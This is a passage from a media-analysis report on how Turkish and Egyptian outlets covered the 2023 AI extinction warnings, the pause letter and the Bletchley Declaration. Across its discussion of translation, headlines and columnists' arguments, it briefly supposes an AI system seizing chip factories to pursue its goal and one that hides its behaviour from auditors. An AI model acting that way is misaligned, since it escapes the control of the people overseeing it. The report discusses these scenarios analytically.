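Hernandez's English-language report for the state agency quoted no critics. Apart from the statement itself, he quoted only the heads of OpenAI, who spoke in favour of regulation. The pro-government Daily Sabah did print the critics' objection in its English-language report, but this difference is little evidence of a political motive, because the newspaper was reusing an American agency's report that already included the critics.

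A second Anadolu text survives in rough English on the local news site Dokuz Eylül, which published it as four undated paragraphs credited to "AA" and to its own news desk. The text refers to "the next generation of highly skilled AI chatbots" and to AI systems "outsmarting humans and working wildly", where the Associated Press had written of a "new generation of highly capable AI chatbots" and of systems "running wild". Most likely, Anadolu translated the Associated Press paragraph into Turkish, and a person or program then translated it back into English.

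The double translation changed small details throughout. "Pandemics" became "epidemics", probably because the everyday Turkish word *salgın* covers both. The Associated Press reported worries about systems outsmarting humans, but Dokuz Eylül wrote of concern that they "are outsmarting" humans, as if this were already happening.

One change reversed the meaning. The Center for AI Safety had presented the statement as a way to overcome people's difficulty in discussing the most severe risks. Dokuz Eylül instead wrote that "many people have expressed their concerns on this issue", which gave readers no sign that the signatories thought they were breaking a silence.

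### A rewritten version

ShiftDelete's article is the only one of the five without an agency credit, but it isn't original reporting. It quotes Hendrycks on "systematic biases, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks, and militarization". The same list, in the same order but with "weaponization" as the last item, is in a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, which the Philadelphia station WHYY republished as *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023). Both articles also include Hinton's remark that machines might surpass people in about five years, rather than the 30 to 50 years he had once expected. Hendrycks's list came from a public Twitter thread, where ShiftDelete could have found it, but the two passages together point to NPR.

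NPR then quoted Hendrycks's argument that societies can manage several risks at once, "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". ShiftDelete left this out, so the list of present dangers looks like a change of subject, and readers miss the main answer to the criticism that talk of extinction distracts from those dangers.

*Experts warned* also misreports the statement. According to its opening paragraph, the experts wanted limits on AI research, but it was the pause letter that called for limits, and only on the most powerful systems. The article mentions the pause letter separately, as another declaration with more than 30,000 supporters, but a reader would think the two groups had asked for much the same thing. It ends by inviting readers to say in the comments whether they believe AI could end the human race.

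Four of the five reports repeated foreign or agency text with little change, and the one that rewrote it most freely was also the least accurate. Local commentary was in principle not hard to find. In Üsküdar University's *Experts warn about artificial intelligence!*, the Istanbul academic Nuri Bingöl compares the possible risks of AI to those of nuclear energy and argues that each country should write its own rules instead of relying on a global authority. The piece is undated and does not concern the 2023 statements, but his view is almost the opposite of OpenAI's proposal, and a sentence of it would have added a Turkish view to Anadolu's report.

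### Words for extinction

The most common Turkish translation of "extinction", *yok olma*, is built on *yok*, the ordinary word for "there is not". *Yok olmak* means to become nothing or to disappear, and people use it for coins, forests and whole civilisations. It does not indicate how something disappears or who causes it. The related verb *yok etmek* means to make something disappear, and takes whoever or whatever is responsible as its subject.

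Headlines can easily obscure this difference. A later example is Kısa Dalga's *Yapay zeka laboratuvarlarında alarm* ("Alarm in the AI laboratories"), published in autumn 2026. Its headline uses *yok etme* (AI destroying humanity), while the summary below uses *yok olma* (humanity ceasing to exist because of AI). Only the summary's wording includes cases in which no machine attacks people, such as someone using AI to design a disease.

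*Nesli tükenme* is the more exact translation of "extinction". *Nesil* means a generation or line of descent, and *tükenmek* means to run out. The phrase is typical of nature programmes and lists of endangered animals. Applied to people, it presents humanity as one species among others, which is close to what the signatories had in mind, but it also makes extinction sound slow and natural. *Soyu tükenmek*, which uses another word for lineage, means the same.

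Sabah's *Yapay zekâ ve nükleer insanlığı yok edebilir* (2026) ("AI and nuclear could destroy humanity") uses the dramatic verb "destroy" in its headline, but its text says that nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI could make humanity's line die out by 2100. The headline therefore presents AI itself as a danger, while the text attributes that danger to people who misuse AI.

The Arabic word for extinction, *inqirad*, comes from a root connected with cutting and gnawing. It is the textbook word for the end of the dinosaurs, and writers also use it for languages and dynasties. On 1 June 2023, Echaab put the phrase *khatar inqirad* ("danger of extinction") in quotation marks, and it used *inqirad* again in its translation of the statement. Egyptian editors would probably have chosen the same word, since it is standard across the Arab world.

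No example of *fana'*, which means perishing or passing away, turned up in reports on the warnings. The word has religious associations. A word from the same root appears in the Qur'an's verse about everyone on earth perishing (55:26), and in Sufi writing *fana'* is the loss of the self in God. The *fana'* of humanity would therefore suggest an end that religion foretells and no regulator could prevent, whereas *inqirad* suggests an event with causes that people might study.

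Turkish borrowed both Arabic words long ago, but neither helps a translator now, because *inkıraz* is an old-fashioned term for the fall of a state and *fena* now just means "bad".

"Existential" is a separate translation problem. Turkish *varoluşsal* and Arabic *wujudi* both come from words for existence and are used in philosophy. Murat Ali Oral used the Turkish term in a business newspaper article, *BM’den yapay zekâ için varoluşsal risk uyarısı* (Oral, 2026) ("UN warning of existential risk from AI"). A reader who does not know the technical sense may take it to mean "very serious". The Arabic phrase also has a political use in Egypt, where officials have for years called Ethiopia's dam on the Nile an existential threat, meaning a threat to the country's water and livelihood rather than the death of every Egyptian. Echaab reported that the signatories considered AI an "existential threat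 to humanity", which goes further than the sentence they had signed.

### Whether "could" survived

The English headlines on the extinction statement varied in how much doubt they kept, and the Western ones were not consistently more careful.

| Outlet | Date | Wording in the headline | What remains of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TribLIVE | 30 May 2023 | "threatens extinction" | Only the attribution to experts |
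| Star-Advertiser | 30 May 2023 | "raises risk of extinction" | "Risk" |
| Timeturk, from Anadolu | 30 May 2023 | "poses 'extinction' threat" | "Threat", and quotation marks |
| The New Daily, Australia | 31 May 2023 | "could lead to human extinction" | "Could" |
| Daily Sabah | 1 June 2023 | "Equal risk to nuclear war" | "Risk", but now with a size |
| ShiftDelete | undated | "Can artificial intelligence bring our demise?" | A question mark |

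Of the six headlines, only the Australian one, The New Daily's *Artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction* (2023), uses the word "could". But none states that AI *will* destroy humanity, and all six attribute the claim to experts or industry leaders. ShiftDelete's headline begins with "Experts warned", a literal translation of *uzmanlar uyardı*, which Turkish editors also use in headlines about everyday subjects such as snow and sunscreen. This familiar opening may well make a warning about extinction seem routine.

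Turkish-language headlines normally express the hedge with a suffix, *-ebilir* or *-abilir*, which is harder to drop than an English "could" because the verb still needs some ending. Sabah kept it in both headline and summary in 2026, as the regional site Sonsöz had in its March 2024 coverage. But the suffix expresses ability as well as possibility, so *yok edebilir* may mean that AI might destroy humanity or that it is able to. A reader who takes it in the second sense will think that AI already has the power and need only decide to use it. ShiftDelete's "Can" probably comes from the same suffix.

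Echaab writes in its opening sentence that, according to experts and executives, AI "constitutes" a danger of extinction. The sentence has no *qad*, the Arabic particle for "may", but little of the uncertainty is lost, because the word "danger" leaves some doubt and the paper attributes the claim.

Translated coverage seems more likely to lose a warning's attribution than to distort its verb. A 2026 headline in Kısa Dalga put the risk that AI will destroy humanity at more than 10 per cent. Only the summary attributed this estimate to one member of a safety team at Anthropic.

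### Television and the Turkish election

Searches turned up no Turkish or Egyptian television discussion of the three events from spring 2023. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because television is an important medium in both countries, but a discussion could easily have aired without leaving any searchable text.

Domestic news may plausibly explain thin coverage in Turkey. The pause letter came seven weeks after the earthquakes of 6 February, which killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. Hinton's departure came in the two weeks before the first round of the presidential and parliamentary elections on 14 May. The extinction statement appeared two days after the presidential runoff of 28 May, in which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan beat Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, and four days before Erdoğan took the oath and named a new cabinet.

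The election clearly did not keep the story out of the news. Timeturk carried Anadolu's report on the day of the extinction statement. Daily Sabah covered the pause letter immediately but took two days to cover the statement, as one would expect from a busy newsroom. However, its June article was slightly longer than its March one, at 18 paragraphs against 15. March is also a poor baseline because the earthquake still dominated the news.

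These are all websites, however, which have almost unlimited space and can post an agency story in minutes. An election would do more to displace the warnings from a front page or an evening bulletin, which have room for only a few subjects. Even there, the election's effect was limited. Two members of the broadcasting regulator counted roughly 60 hours of live rally coverage on TRT Haber in April, about 8 per cent of the month's airtime, although that leaves out studio debate and ordinary election news. A proper test of displacement would compare front pages and bulletins from 30 May to 3 June with those of a quieter week, and count how much foreign science news of any kind they carried.

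Egypt had no national vote until December, but the pause letter arrived in the first week of Ramadan, when Egyptian channels give much of the evening to drama serials. From 15 April, the war in neighbouring Sudan took up much of the foreign news. Either could have kept the warnings off the air, but neither explanation can be tested without dated Egyptian reports or programme listings.

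## Mid-2023: columnists who said the fear was exaggerated

In the weeks after the extinction statement, two Egyptian columnists told their readers not to panic about AI. Their columns, dated 9 June and 20 July, both survive in English. Neither mentions the statement, the pause letter or OpenAI, and one is almost entirely about office work, so the timing is weak evidence that they were replying to the scientists.

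People who call the fear of AI exaggerated may mean any of four things. They may think that AI will not destroy most jobs, that machines will always depend on human direction, that the warnings are hype that serves the Western companies building AI, or that acting on the warnings would keep poorer countries from catching up. A writer can hold one of these views and reject the rest.

### Two Egyptian columns

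Abdel Latif El Menawy, who ran the news department of Egyptian state television until 2011, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Jobs* for the private daily Al-Masry Al-Youm. The English translation, by Asaf Zilberfarb for the American news agency The Media Line, gives the day but no year. The year is very probably 2023, because an archived copy existed by May 2024, which rules out any later year, and a remark about advertisements for text-generating services fits the months after ChatGPT's release.

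El Menawy compares AI to office programs, which once displaced large numbers of secretaries and accountants and caused similar fears. He says a database still needs a skilled operator. He finds it "unfathomable" that AI could direct all operations and make human input unnecessary, and concludes that technology has cut jobs, but not enough to justify "fear and panic". He thus makes the claim about jobs, supports it with the claim about human direction, and makes neither of the other two.

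Ehab Saber's *There Is No Need To Fear Artificial Intelligence* appeared in the state-aligned daily Al-Watan. The column certainly dates from 2023, because Saber calls the Threads app "newly launched", and Meta released it on 5 July 2023.

The headline makes a stronger claim than the column. Saber had used AI to summarise texts and found it quick and accurate, but thought it unfinished. He argues that AI can only work with what users "feed" it and cannot create knowledge "from thin air", so readers should not overstate its abilities. Yet he also calls its dangers "plentiful and frightening", meaning doctored images, invented texts and deepfakes, which ordinary people struggle to recognise. He reports the prediction that thousands of jobs will vanish without disputing it. He makes only a weak version of the claim about human direction, namely that AI depends on people for its material.

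### Turkish counterparts

Searches of four Turkish papers found no similar columns. The papers were the Islamist and pro-government Yeni Şafak, the pro-government Sabah, the secular Cumhuriyet and the left-wing Evrensel. The searches missed at least one column, the Evrensel piece on AI companies' exaggerations in Çetin's sample, and other Turkish-language papers were not searched. The Turkish examples below therefore come from less obvious places, including a company blog, an engineers' magazine and a literary website. None comes from the secular opposition press, and several are undated or later than 2023.

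The most direct Turkish rejection of the pause letter came from the consultant Halil Aksu, who answered it with a "very strong NO" on the blog of the consultancy Digitopia on 10 May 2023. Aksu describes AI as part of the "operating system of civilization", along with fire, the alphabet, gunpowder, banks and the steam engine, and argues that most such inventions once felt like the devil's work and the end of humanity.

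Western critics used the same argument. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, written from Greece on 30 March, Spinellis (2023) said that people had always "played with fire" and dealt with the consequences later. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compares it with the famine that writers predicted in the 1960s.

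History does give a reason to be suspicious of prophets, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Any living author would find a record of survival, because nobody would be left to write if an invention had ended humanity. The famine example also weakens the argument, since the prediction failed partly because plant breeders took hunger seriously and developed better wheat and rice. And governments do restrict some of the items on Aksu's list. Most countries, for example, control the sale of guns more tightly than that of steam engines.

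Unlike Aksu, Spinellis also accused the signatories of a double standard. He thought AI's mostly unproven risks were no more serious than those of fossil fuels, and suspected that the signatories were alarmed because, for once, the people under threat were not "conveniently far from us". A Turkish or Egyptian columnist could have made this point with more force. Even if the accusation is fair, the right response might be to take both dangers seriously.

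Some Turkish commentators accepted the letter's warning. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Turkish law publisher Legal, starts from the researchers' concerns and discusses whether governments could agree on global rules.

### Whether most jobs are safe

El Menawy's comparison with office software is partly sensible, because a trade can shrink without the whole workforce shrinking. But it assumes that the new machine will need an operator as the old one did, which is exactly what people who fear for their jobs dispute. Difficulty imagining an outcome is also weak evidence that it won't happen.

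Egyptian labour data from 2025 give him some support. In May the Egyptian Center for Economic Studies reported a general 4 per cent rise in the number of jobs, although AI was radically changing demand in information technology and software. The Union of Arab Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Egyptian Jobs* (2025) described the centre's next warning as an "earthquake", but the underlying figures were less alarming. Demand for administrative and clerical workers fell in the third quarter, while demand for skilled manual and professional workers rose slightly. This is roughly the pattern El Menawy described, including the losses among office staff. However, one quarter's figures cannot separate the effects of AI from other changes in the economy, and they are little guide to the effects of the stronger systems that came later.

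In *Good and bad omens on AI*, published in Al-Ahram Weekly, Mohieldin (2024) cited a wider estimate from the International Monetary Fund that AI may affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. These figures measure "exposure", which includes workers whom AI makes more productive, so 40 per cent is not a forecast of unemployment. They suggest a smaller immediate shock in a country like Egypt than in Germany, and perhaps a smaller benefit.

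Al-Masry Al-Youm had no single position on the question. A column it published on 6 September (the year is unclear from the translation) begins by saying that serious studies "confirm that many of our jobs will disappear".

In Turkey, *Should we get ready for AI's takeover?* (Gürkan, 2022) appeared in the pro-government Daily Sabah more than a year before the extinction statement. Kerem Gürkan dismissed the image of "crazy robots shooting at innocent humans" and said that people should fear the economic damage instead. He expected AI to replace most of the workforce, though perhaps not in this decade. El Menawy and Gürkan both reject a fear of AI, but the danger Gürkan considers realistic is the one El Menawy calls unfounded. Neither answers the signatories of the extinction statement, who did not mention jobs and could be right even if workers kept theirs for decades.

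### Whether machines can outgrow human direction

This claim comes closer to addressing the scientists' warning, because an AI system that people can always direct could not cause a loss of control. El Menawy argues that human beings are "integral" to all technological development. That is true, but it does not show that people can stop what they start, just as they cannot always stop the forest fires they cause.

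Saber's reason, that AI needs human data, fairly described the chatbots he had used, but it is not true of AI in general. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any person, using only the rules and games against itself. Even a system that learns everything from people may combine what it has learned in ways no single person could, or much faster than a person could.

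Laila Alghalban, a linguist at Kafr el-Sheikh University, makes the claim more cautiously in *Beyond the tech hype* (2025). She wrote in the state-owned Egyptian Gazette that it was "still a matter of assumptions" whether people and machines would ever fight for power, and that people "still" had the upper hand. (The Gazette dates the article to May 2025, but the article's survey of BBC headlines stops in 2019, so she may have written it much earlier.) She blames Hollywood for much of the fear. In Turkey, *Toward Singularity*, an essay from the pro-government think tank SETA, reports the view that predictions of robot dominance are exaggerated, and also describes AI as transforming life "at an astonishing pace".

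The signatories' argument does not require a Hollywood robot. *Can artificial intelligence be dangerous to humanity*, an undated article on the Turkish site STRASAM, gives an example without one. In it, a machine whose only goal is to play better chess takes over the world's chip factories to make more chips for itself, wrecking the industry and perhaps the financial markets. The writer asks whether this is possible and answers, "Yes, I think it could." The article also gives the machine a "digital consciousness" and an "obsession", which make the example less convincing and which the argument does not need.

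The signatories were less certain than the headlines suggested. Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that disinformation and political manipulation were easy to predict, but harm from systems that depart from their programmers' objectives was not. He wanted researchers to study both. Bengio and Saber agreed almost entirely about disinformation.

One report in the Turkish press, Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus* (June 2023), did answer the extinction statement directly, by quoting an American, Gary Marcus. He had signed the pause letter but declined to sign the statement. Marcus was not very worried about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were "not that concrete", but he was worried that companies were building systems "that we don't have very good control over". A reader who saw only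 the headline would have assumed Marcus thought AI was safe.

His demand for concrete scenarios is reasonable for anyone who has to write a law or plan for an emergency. It is less useful for judging how likely the danger is, because an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not, as when a weak chess player faces a champion.

*Artificial Intelligence And Rabita*, an undated essay on the Turkish literary website İzEdebiyat, raises a different, religious objection. It criticises both people who glorify AI and people who treat it as satanic. It argues that AI predicts from data and has no real wisdom, so treating such a limited technology as sacred offends against *tawhid*, the oneness of God. No Western critic discussed here makes this argument, and it explains why talk of a superhuman machine might repel a believer who knew nothing about computing. But an objection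 to revering AI does not show that AI is safe. The signatories compared AI with pandemics, and a virus can kill people who attribute no divine power to it. One essay on a literary site is also very weak evidence of Islamist opinion in general.

In *Humans vs AI*, a columnist for the pro-government Daily Sabah expresses a related unease, doubting whether humanity can progress by building "soulless machines" and asking how people will deal with ethics and the soul. This is a real worry about AI, but not about human survival.

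### The hype charge

Neither Egyptian columnist accused the scientists or the companies of bad faith, though Western critics did so almost at once. An Agence France-Presse report, *Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics*, quoted the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whose research the pause letter cited. She complained that its writers "say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper". In April the British economic historian Skidelsky (2023) asked whether the industry's figures sincerely wanted to slow down or were "merely jockeying for position". The German left-wing magazine Wildcat called the letter a publicity stunt for the whole industry and noted that calls for regulation are a common way to keep smaller competitors out.

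By September, policy institutes were making the charge too. Carnegie Endowment (2023) discussed politicians' new interest in superintelligence alongside the AI companies' own language. OpenAI was advertising future systems with "power beyond any technology yet created", and Anthropic employees had compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb.

State-aligned papers in both countries printed material that supported the charge, all of it from foreign sources. Daily Sabah had ended its March report on the pause letter with Cory Doctorow's "pump and dump" remark. On 12 April, Daily Sabah (2023) ran another Agence France-Presse story, which said that Elon Musk had bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter "even though" he had just called for a pause, and that he had suggested creating a rival to ChatGPT. Of the Turkish coverage in those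 months, this story came closest to describing the pause as rivalry between Western firms. In Egypt, Egyptian Gazette's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023) appeared on 28 August with a Paris dateline and the credit "News Wires". It reported criticism of longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a leading moral priority, and of its role in turning the AI debate towards extinction.

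The most developed Turkish version came later, from the left. In Elektrik Mühendisliği's *Yapay Zeka ve Emek* (2025) ("AI and labour"), the economist Özgür Narin argues that AI is perhaps the most advanced case of what Marx called commodity fetishism, in which relations between people come to look like relations between things. Narin says that people ready to worship AI and people who flee from it in fear both treat it as something that moves by itself, like the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", so neither group sees the workers whose labour produced it or the technology monopolies that own the machinery. Those monopolies feed the illusion by attributing powers to AI and spreading "bright" hopes. Bianet's *In the shadow of the intelligent machine* similarly tells readers to ask who designed a technology and for whom.

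Narin goes further than Skidelsky or Wildcat, who mainly ask what a few companies gain from one letter. He asks why people find a frightening machine so believable, and his answer would apply even if every signatory were honest. But he does not make the usual charge of hype, because the companies in his account sell power and hope rather than fear. His argument draws on Marx, Goethe and the history of British industry, and little of it is specifically Turkish. Ownership also does not settle the question of control, since a reactor that belongs to its workers can still melt down.

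Alghalban thinks *optimism* about AI serves the elites. If companies gain from both fear and hope, a reader cannot tell from the companies' interests which is justified.

The charge of hype also does not easily explain the many signatories who, like Hinton, had no company to promote. Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *AI: Foe or Ally?* quotes his reason for leaving Google. Bengio, a university researcher, wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier and blamed commercial competition for the danger. The companies also seem unlikely to have invented the extinction statement, since according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, it went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and only then to the big laboratories, where some employees signed.

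The companies may still have used the fear for their own benefit. Altman could sincerely fear his product and still enjoy having senators consult him about it. Professors also have interests, such as fame and research money, although Hinton and Bengio were already famous.

The pause letter itself complained of rivalry between companies, in a passage that DW quoted. Six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that company heads had not stopped because they were in a "race to the bottom". Musk's purchase of processors is as consistent with that account as with hypocrisy. A company head who expects everyone else to carry on has a reason to ask for a general halt and to keep buying equipment until it comes.

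### Catching up

The Egyptian columns discussed here argue for catching up in AI, but none claims that the warnings would hold poorer countries back. Mahmoud Mohieldin, a former Egyptian investment minister, argued in February 2024 that the Global South could meet the challenge only by mastering AI. His three steps were rules for data, better digital networks and, above all, education. Without them, the new industrial revolution would "come and go and leave us in our wake", as earlier ones had. He did not think the danger was invented, and he described Henry Kissinger's last article, on the risk of an AI arms race between the United States and China, without mockery.

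A week earlier, Al-Ahram Weekly's *Narrowing the AI gap* (2024) had urged Arab governments to join global AI initiatives and help define their priorities. The complaint behind such columns is that other people are making the decisions. An American research centre made the same complaint when it introduced an interview with Rizk and Shah (2024), observing that debates about AI have rarely considered the Middle East. In *AI: New religion or rising power?*, Badrawi (2026) told readers of Al-Ahram that the new divide was between those who write algorithms and "those who live within them".

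The closest Turkish argument is Nuri Bingöl's, in the undated comment from Üsküdar University. Bingöl wants no obstacles for institutions that need AI capacity below the level of a national threat. He opposes global supervision and would instead audit each finished model for its effects on people's lives and rights. Such an audit could catch a program that unfairly refuses loans, but it would help less against a system that had already learned to hide its behaviour from auditors.

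The explicit claim that alarm hurts the less well-off comes from Washington, in the CSIS commentary. It is a weak objection to the pause letter, because no laboratory in Turkey or Egypt was close to training a system that the pause would have covered. If the leading laboratories had stopped for six months, everyone behind them would have caught up slightly.

However, the letter's longer-term requests, such as legal liability and the tracking of computing power, could put smaller companies and some countries at a disadvantage. OpenAI can afford lawyers to deal with such rules more easily than a new company in Cairo can, and governments that track powerful chips can also decide which countries may buy them. An Egyptian or Turkish columnist could have added to the Western debate by extending Wildcat's point about smaller competitors from firms to countries.

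Even so, extinction would also wipe out the countries that had failed to catch up. A country without an AI industry would bear the risk while receiving little of the profit, so its government has good reason to want a say in the rules.

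## November 2023: Turkey signs the Bletchley Declaration and OpenAI dismisses its chief

Turkey gained a modest say in such rules on 1 November 2023, when it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park, England. The governments agreed that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. None of the few Turkish accounts of the summit found for this report mentioned that Turkey had endorsed this warning.

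Sixteen days later, the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, and brought him back within the week. Some Western journalists treated the episode as a quarrel over the dangers of AI. The Turkish reports found from that week are mainly about investors, staff and board seats. There are no Egyptian examples for either event, so the two countries can be compared only on the declaration itself.

### What the governments agreed

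The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", then covers risks in daily life, such as bias, loss of privacy and faked content. Only the fourth paragraph deals with "frontier" AI, which the governments defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do harm.

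The governments said that people might misuse these models on purpose, or that there might be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control. They said the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do, and they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In their strongest sentence, they warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

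The declaration covers loss of control, but only vaguely. "Unintentional" harm would include harm from a machine that resists correction, but also from a faulty program that blacks out a country and that engineers can switch off at once. "Catastrophic" harm need not mean extinction, since an epidemic that kills one person in a thousand would be a catastrophe. The words "extinction", "existential" and "humanity" do not appear in the text. A government could endorse all of it without taking a position on what the scientists had said in May.

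The negotiators changed at least two words in the declaration's strongest sentence. Fortune (2023) reported on a draft dated 16 October that attributed the harm to the models' "most dangerous capabilities", which became the more neutral "most significant capabilities" in the final version. The negotiators also strengthened "significant" harm to "serious" harm and kept "catastrophic". Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, so the ministries involved probably had about a week to object to "catastrophic" before the summit began.

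The declaration's promises are mild. The governments promised to identify risks of shared concern, study them together, and develop national policies, including tools for testing AI systems. They also supported an international research network and agreed to meet again in 2024. They set no deadline, budget or penalty, and noted that approaches might differ with each country's circumstances and laws. Under the declaration, companies that build frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the governments only "encourage" those involved to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. A commentary published in Fortune (2023) that day found few firm commitments and described this as expected of a compromise among rivals that included the United States and China.

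| | Pause letter (March) | Extinction statement (May) | Bletchley Declaration (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed it | Researchers and some company heads | Researchers and heads of leading laboratories | 28 countries and the EU |
| Gravest outcome named | Losing control of civilisation | Extinction | "Catastrophic" harm |
| What it asks or promises | A six-month halt, then regulation | Global priority, but no particular policy | Joint research, national policies, more meetings |
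| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The declaration does not mention a pause. Its signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, so a ministry could endorse it while also funding a national language model. The text also discusses the "digital divide" and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. These passages address, at least on paper, the complaint about being left behind that Egyptian columnists made a few months later. The Turkish government could have presented the declaration to the public as a document about development and hardly mentioned catastrophe.

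### How a country got on the list

The list under the declaration has 28 countries and the European Union. Turkey appears as Türkiye, the name its government prefers in English. The other Middle Eastern countries on it are Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the African ones are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not Egypt.

The British page carries no signatures or ministers' names, although officials and journalists usually speak of countries "signing" the declaration. It lists the countries under the heading "The countries represented were". To be listed, a country had to be invited to the summit and attend.

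Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to plan the summit, explained on X that the venue was small and that only about 100 people would attend. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), the organisers wanted a rough balance of cabinet ministers, company heads, academics and civil society groups. A later article by UKTN (2023) cited a report that Britain had invited only six of the EU's 27 members by 7 September: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Those six are the only EU members listed under the declaration. Britain's invitations therefore seem to have settled much of the list, although UKTN also expected South Africa, which is missing.

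Searches for this report found no published explanation of how Britain chose the countries and no record of an invitation to Egypt. Egypt may not have been invited, or it may have declined. Its absence, like Sweden's, does not show that it rejected the warning. Countries could join later, as New Zealand did in October 2024. Egypt had not done so by February 2025, when British officials last updated the page, but hardly any other country had either.

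The organisers invited people from both sides of the argument over the extinction statement. The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement, as well as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work mostly on present harms such as biased software.

### What Turkish readers could learn about the summit

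The best Turkish account found is from EDAM, a foreign and economic policy think tank in Istanbul. EDAM's *Yapay Zeka Güvenliği Zirvesi’den Beklentiler* (2023) ("Expectations of the AI Safety Summit") reports that a deputy minister from the Ministry of Industry and Technology represented Turkey, but does not give a name. Several searches in Turkish found no record of what the deputy minister said at Bletchley, and no report from the ministry, Anadolu Agency or a national newspaper that Turkey had signed. Such reports may still exist, so it is unclear whether the state media told their audience about the endorsement.

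Ukraine also sent a deputy minister, Georgiy Dubynskiy, and its Ministry of Digital Transformation announced this the same day. *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023) states that Ukraine signed and quotes Dubynskiy on AI's uses in both cyberattack and defence. Evidently, a ministry could issue a press release even when the country had sent only a deputy minister.

EDAM wrote its paper as the summit opened, so the paper covers the agenda rather than the declaration. It explains how frontier models differ from narrow programs like Google Translate or a chess bot, and describes the summit's two main subjects, misuse and loss of control. It gives examples of misuse, including large-scale loss of life and attacks on critical infrastructure, but covers loss of control in one sentence without an example. A reader new to the idea would not learn from it how people might lose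 control of a computer program.

The paper gives much more space to objections. Critics complained that the agenda focused on technology that did not yet exist and neglected problems that governments could solve soon. They also thought companies had too much influence, and that letting them regulate themselves would repeat governments' mistakes with social media in the early 2010s. EDAM's footnotes for these objections cite a British technology site and a British think tank, so this criticism also came from abroad. EDAM itself was mildly in favour of the summit. It doubted that the summit would have much concrete effect, but considered it no small achievement to hold a high-level meeting meant to help China, the EU, the United States and the big companies act together. It also thought the summit might lead to long-term cooperation, as the UN climate conferences had.

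Two less expert accounts are available in English. Istanbul Gelisim University's *The First Global Artificial Intelligence Security Summit Was Held* is an undated notice on the university's website, under the logistics management programme. *Rishi Sunak; “Think of artificial intelligence as a co-pilot”* comes from TBMag, a magazine for Turkish professionals in Britain.

The university notice passes on the warning as "very dangerous situations that AI will cause knowingly or unknowingly". The declaration's "deliberate" harm most naturally means harm by a person who misuses a model. In the notice, the AI itself does harm "knowingly", a more frightening idea that the governments had not agreed on. The notice also says "human surveillance" where the declaration says "human oversight", probably because Turkish *gözetim* can mean either.

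TBMag leads with the British prime minister's assurance that AI would be a "co-pilot" at work and not a "job usurper". The article follows the declaration's first three paragraphs closely, covering opportunities, daily life, human rights and faked content. It then skips the fourth, on frontier AI and catastrophe, and resumes with the plans for joint research. Its readers learned that AI threatens privacy and fairness, but not that 28 countries thought it might do catastrophic harm. The omission may simply be careless editing, since the article also wrongly describes Enigma, the German cipher machine, as the first computer and says that Alan Turing built it in 1926.

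Both accounts call the gathering a "security" summit. Turkish has one common word, *güvenlik*, for both safety and security. AI safety is largely about systems that do harm without any enemy, while "security" suggests hackers and foreign armies. "Frontier" is also hard to translate. EDAM used *öncü*, which means "pioneering" and sounds like praise. Three years later, Anadolu Agency's *Dışişleri Bakanı Fidan "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* ("Foreign Minister Fidan attended the meeting on 'Control of Frontier AI Models'") used *sınır*, a border or limit, and added the English word in brackets.

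Neither the university nor TBMag mentioned that Turkey was one of the 28. Both wrote of 28 countries "including" the United States, China and the EU, mistakenly counting the EU as a country. The confusion may come from the UK government's press release (2023), which opens with "Leading AI nations" and singles out the United States, China and the EU. Turkey is 25th in the alphabetical list under the declaration, so a writer summarising the announcement in a hurry could easily have missed it.

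Some Turkish media carried a plain warning about loss of control before the summit. Cumhuriyet's *UK warns of risks posed by AI, calling for joint action*, on the secular opposition newspaper's English pages, quoted Britain's deputy prime minister on "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves". He said that the response to AI would help "to define the fate of humanity". His wording is far easier to understand than the declaration's "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A reader who relied on this article would have thought of the danger as a British concern.

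The timing was poor for a story about AI in either country because the war in Gaza had begun on 7 October. On 1 November, the day of the declaration, the first wounded Palestinians and foreign passport holders left Gaza for Egypt through the Rafah crossing, and three days later Turkey recalled its ambassador from Israel. Egyptian editors were covering a war on their country's border, and Egypt had no delegation at Bletchley. That would be enough to explain thin coverage of the summit, but how much they published about it is an open question.

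### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business. The board's duty was to the company's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to investors. In principle, the directors could stop profitable work that they considered dangerous.

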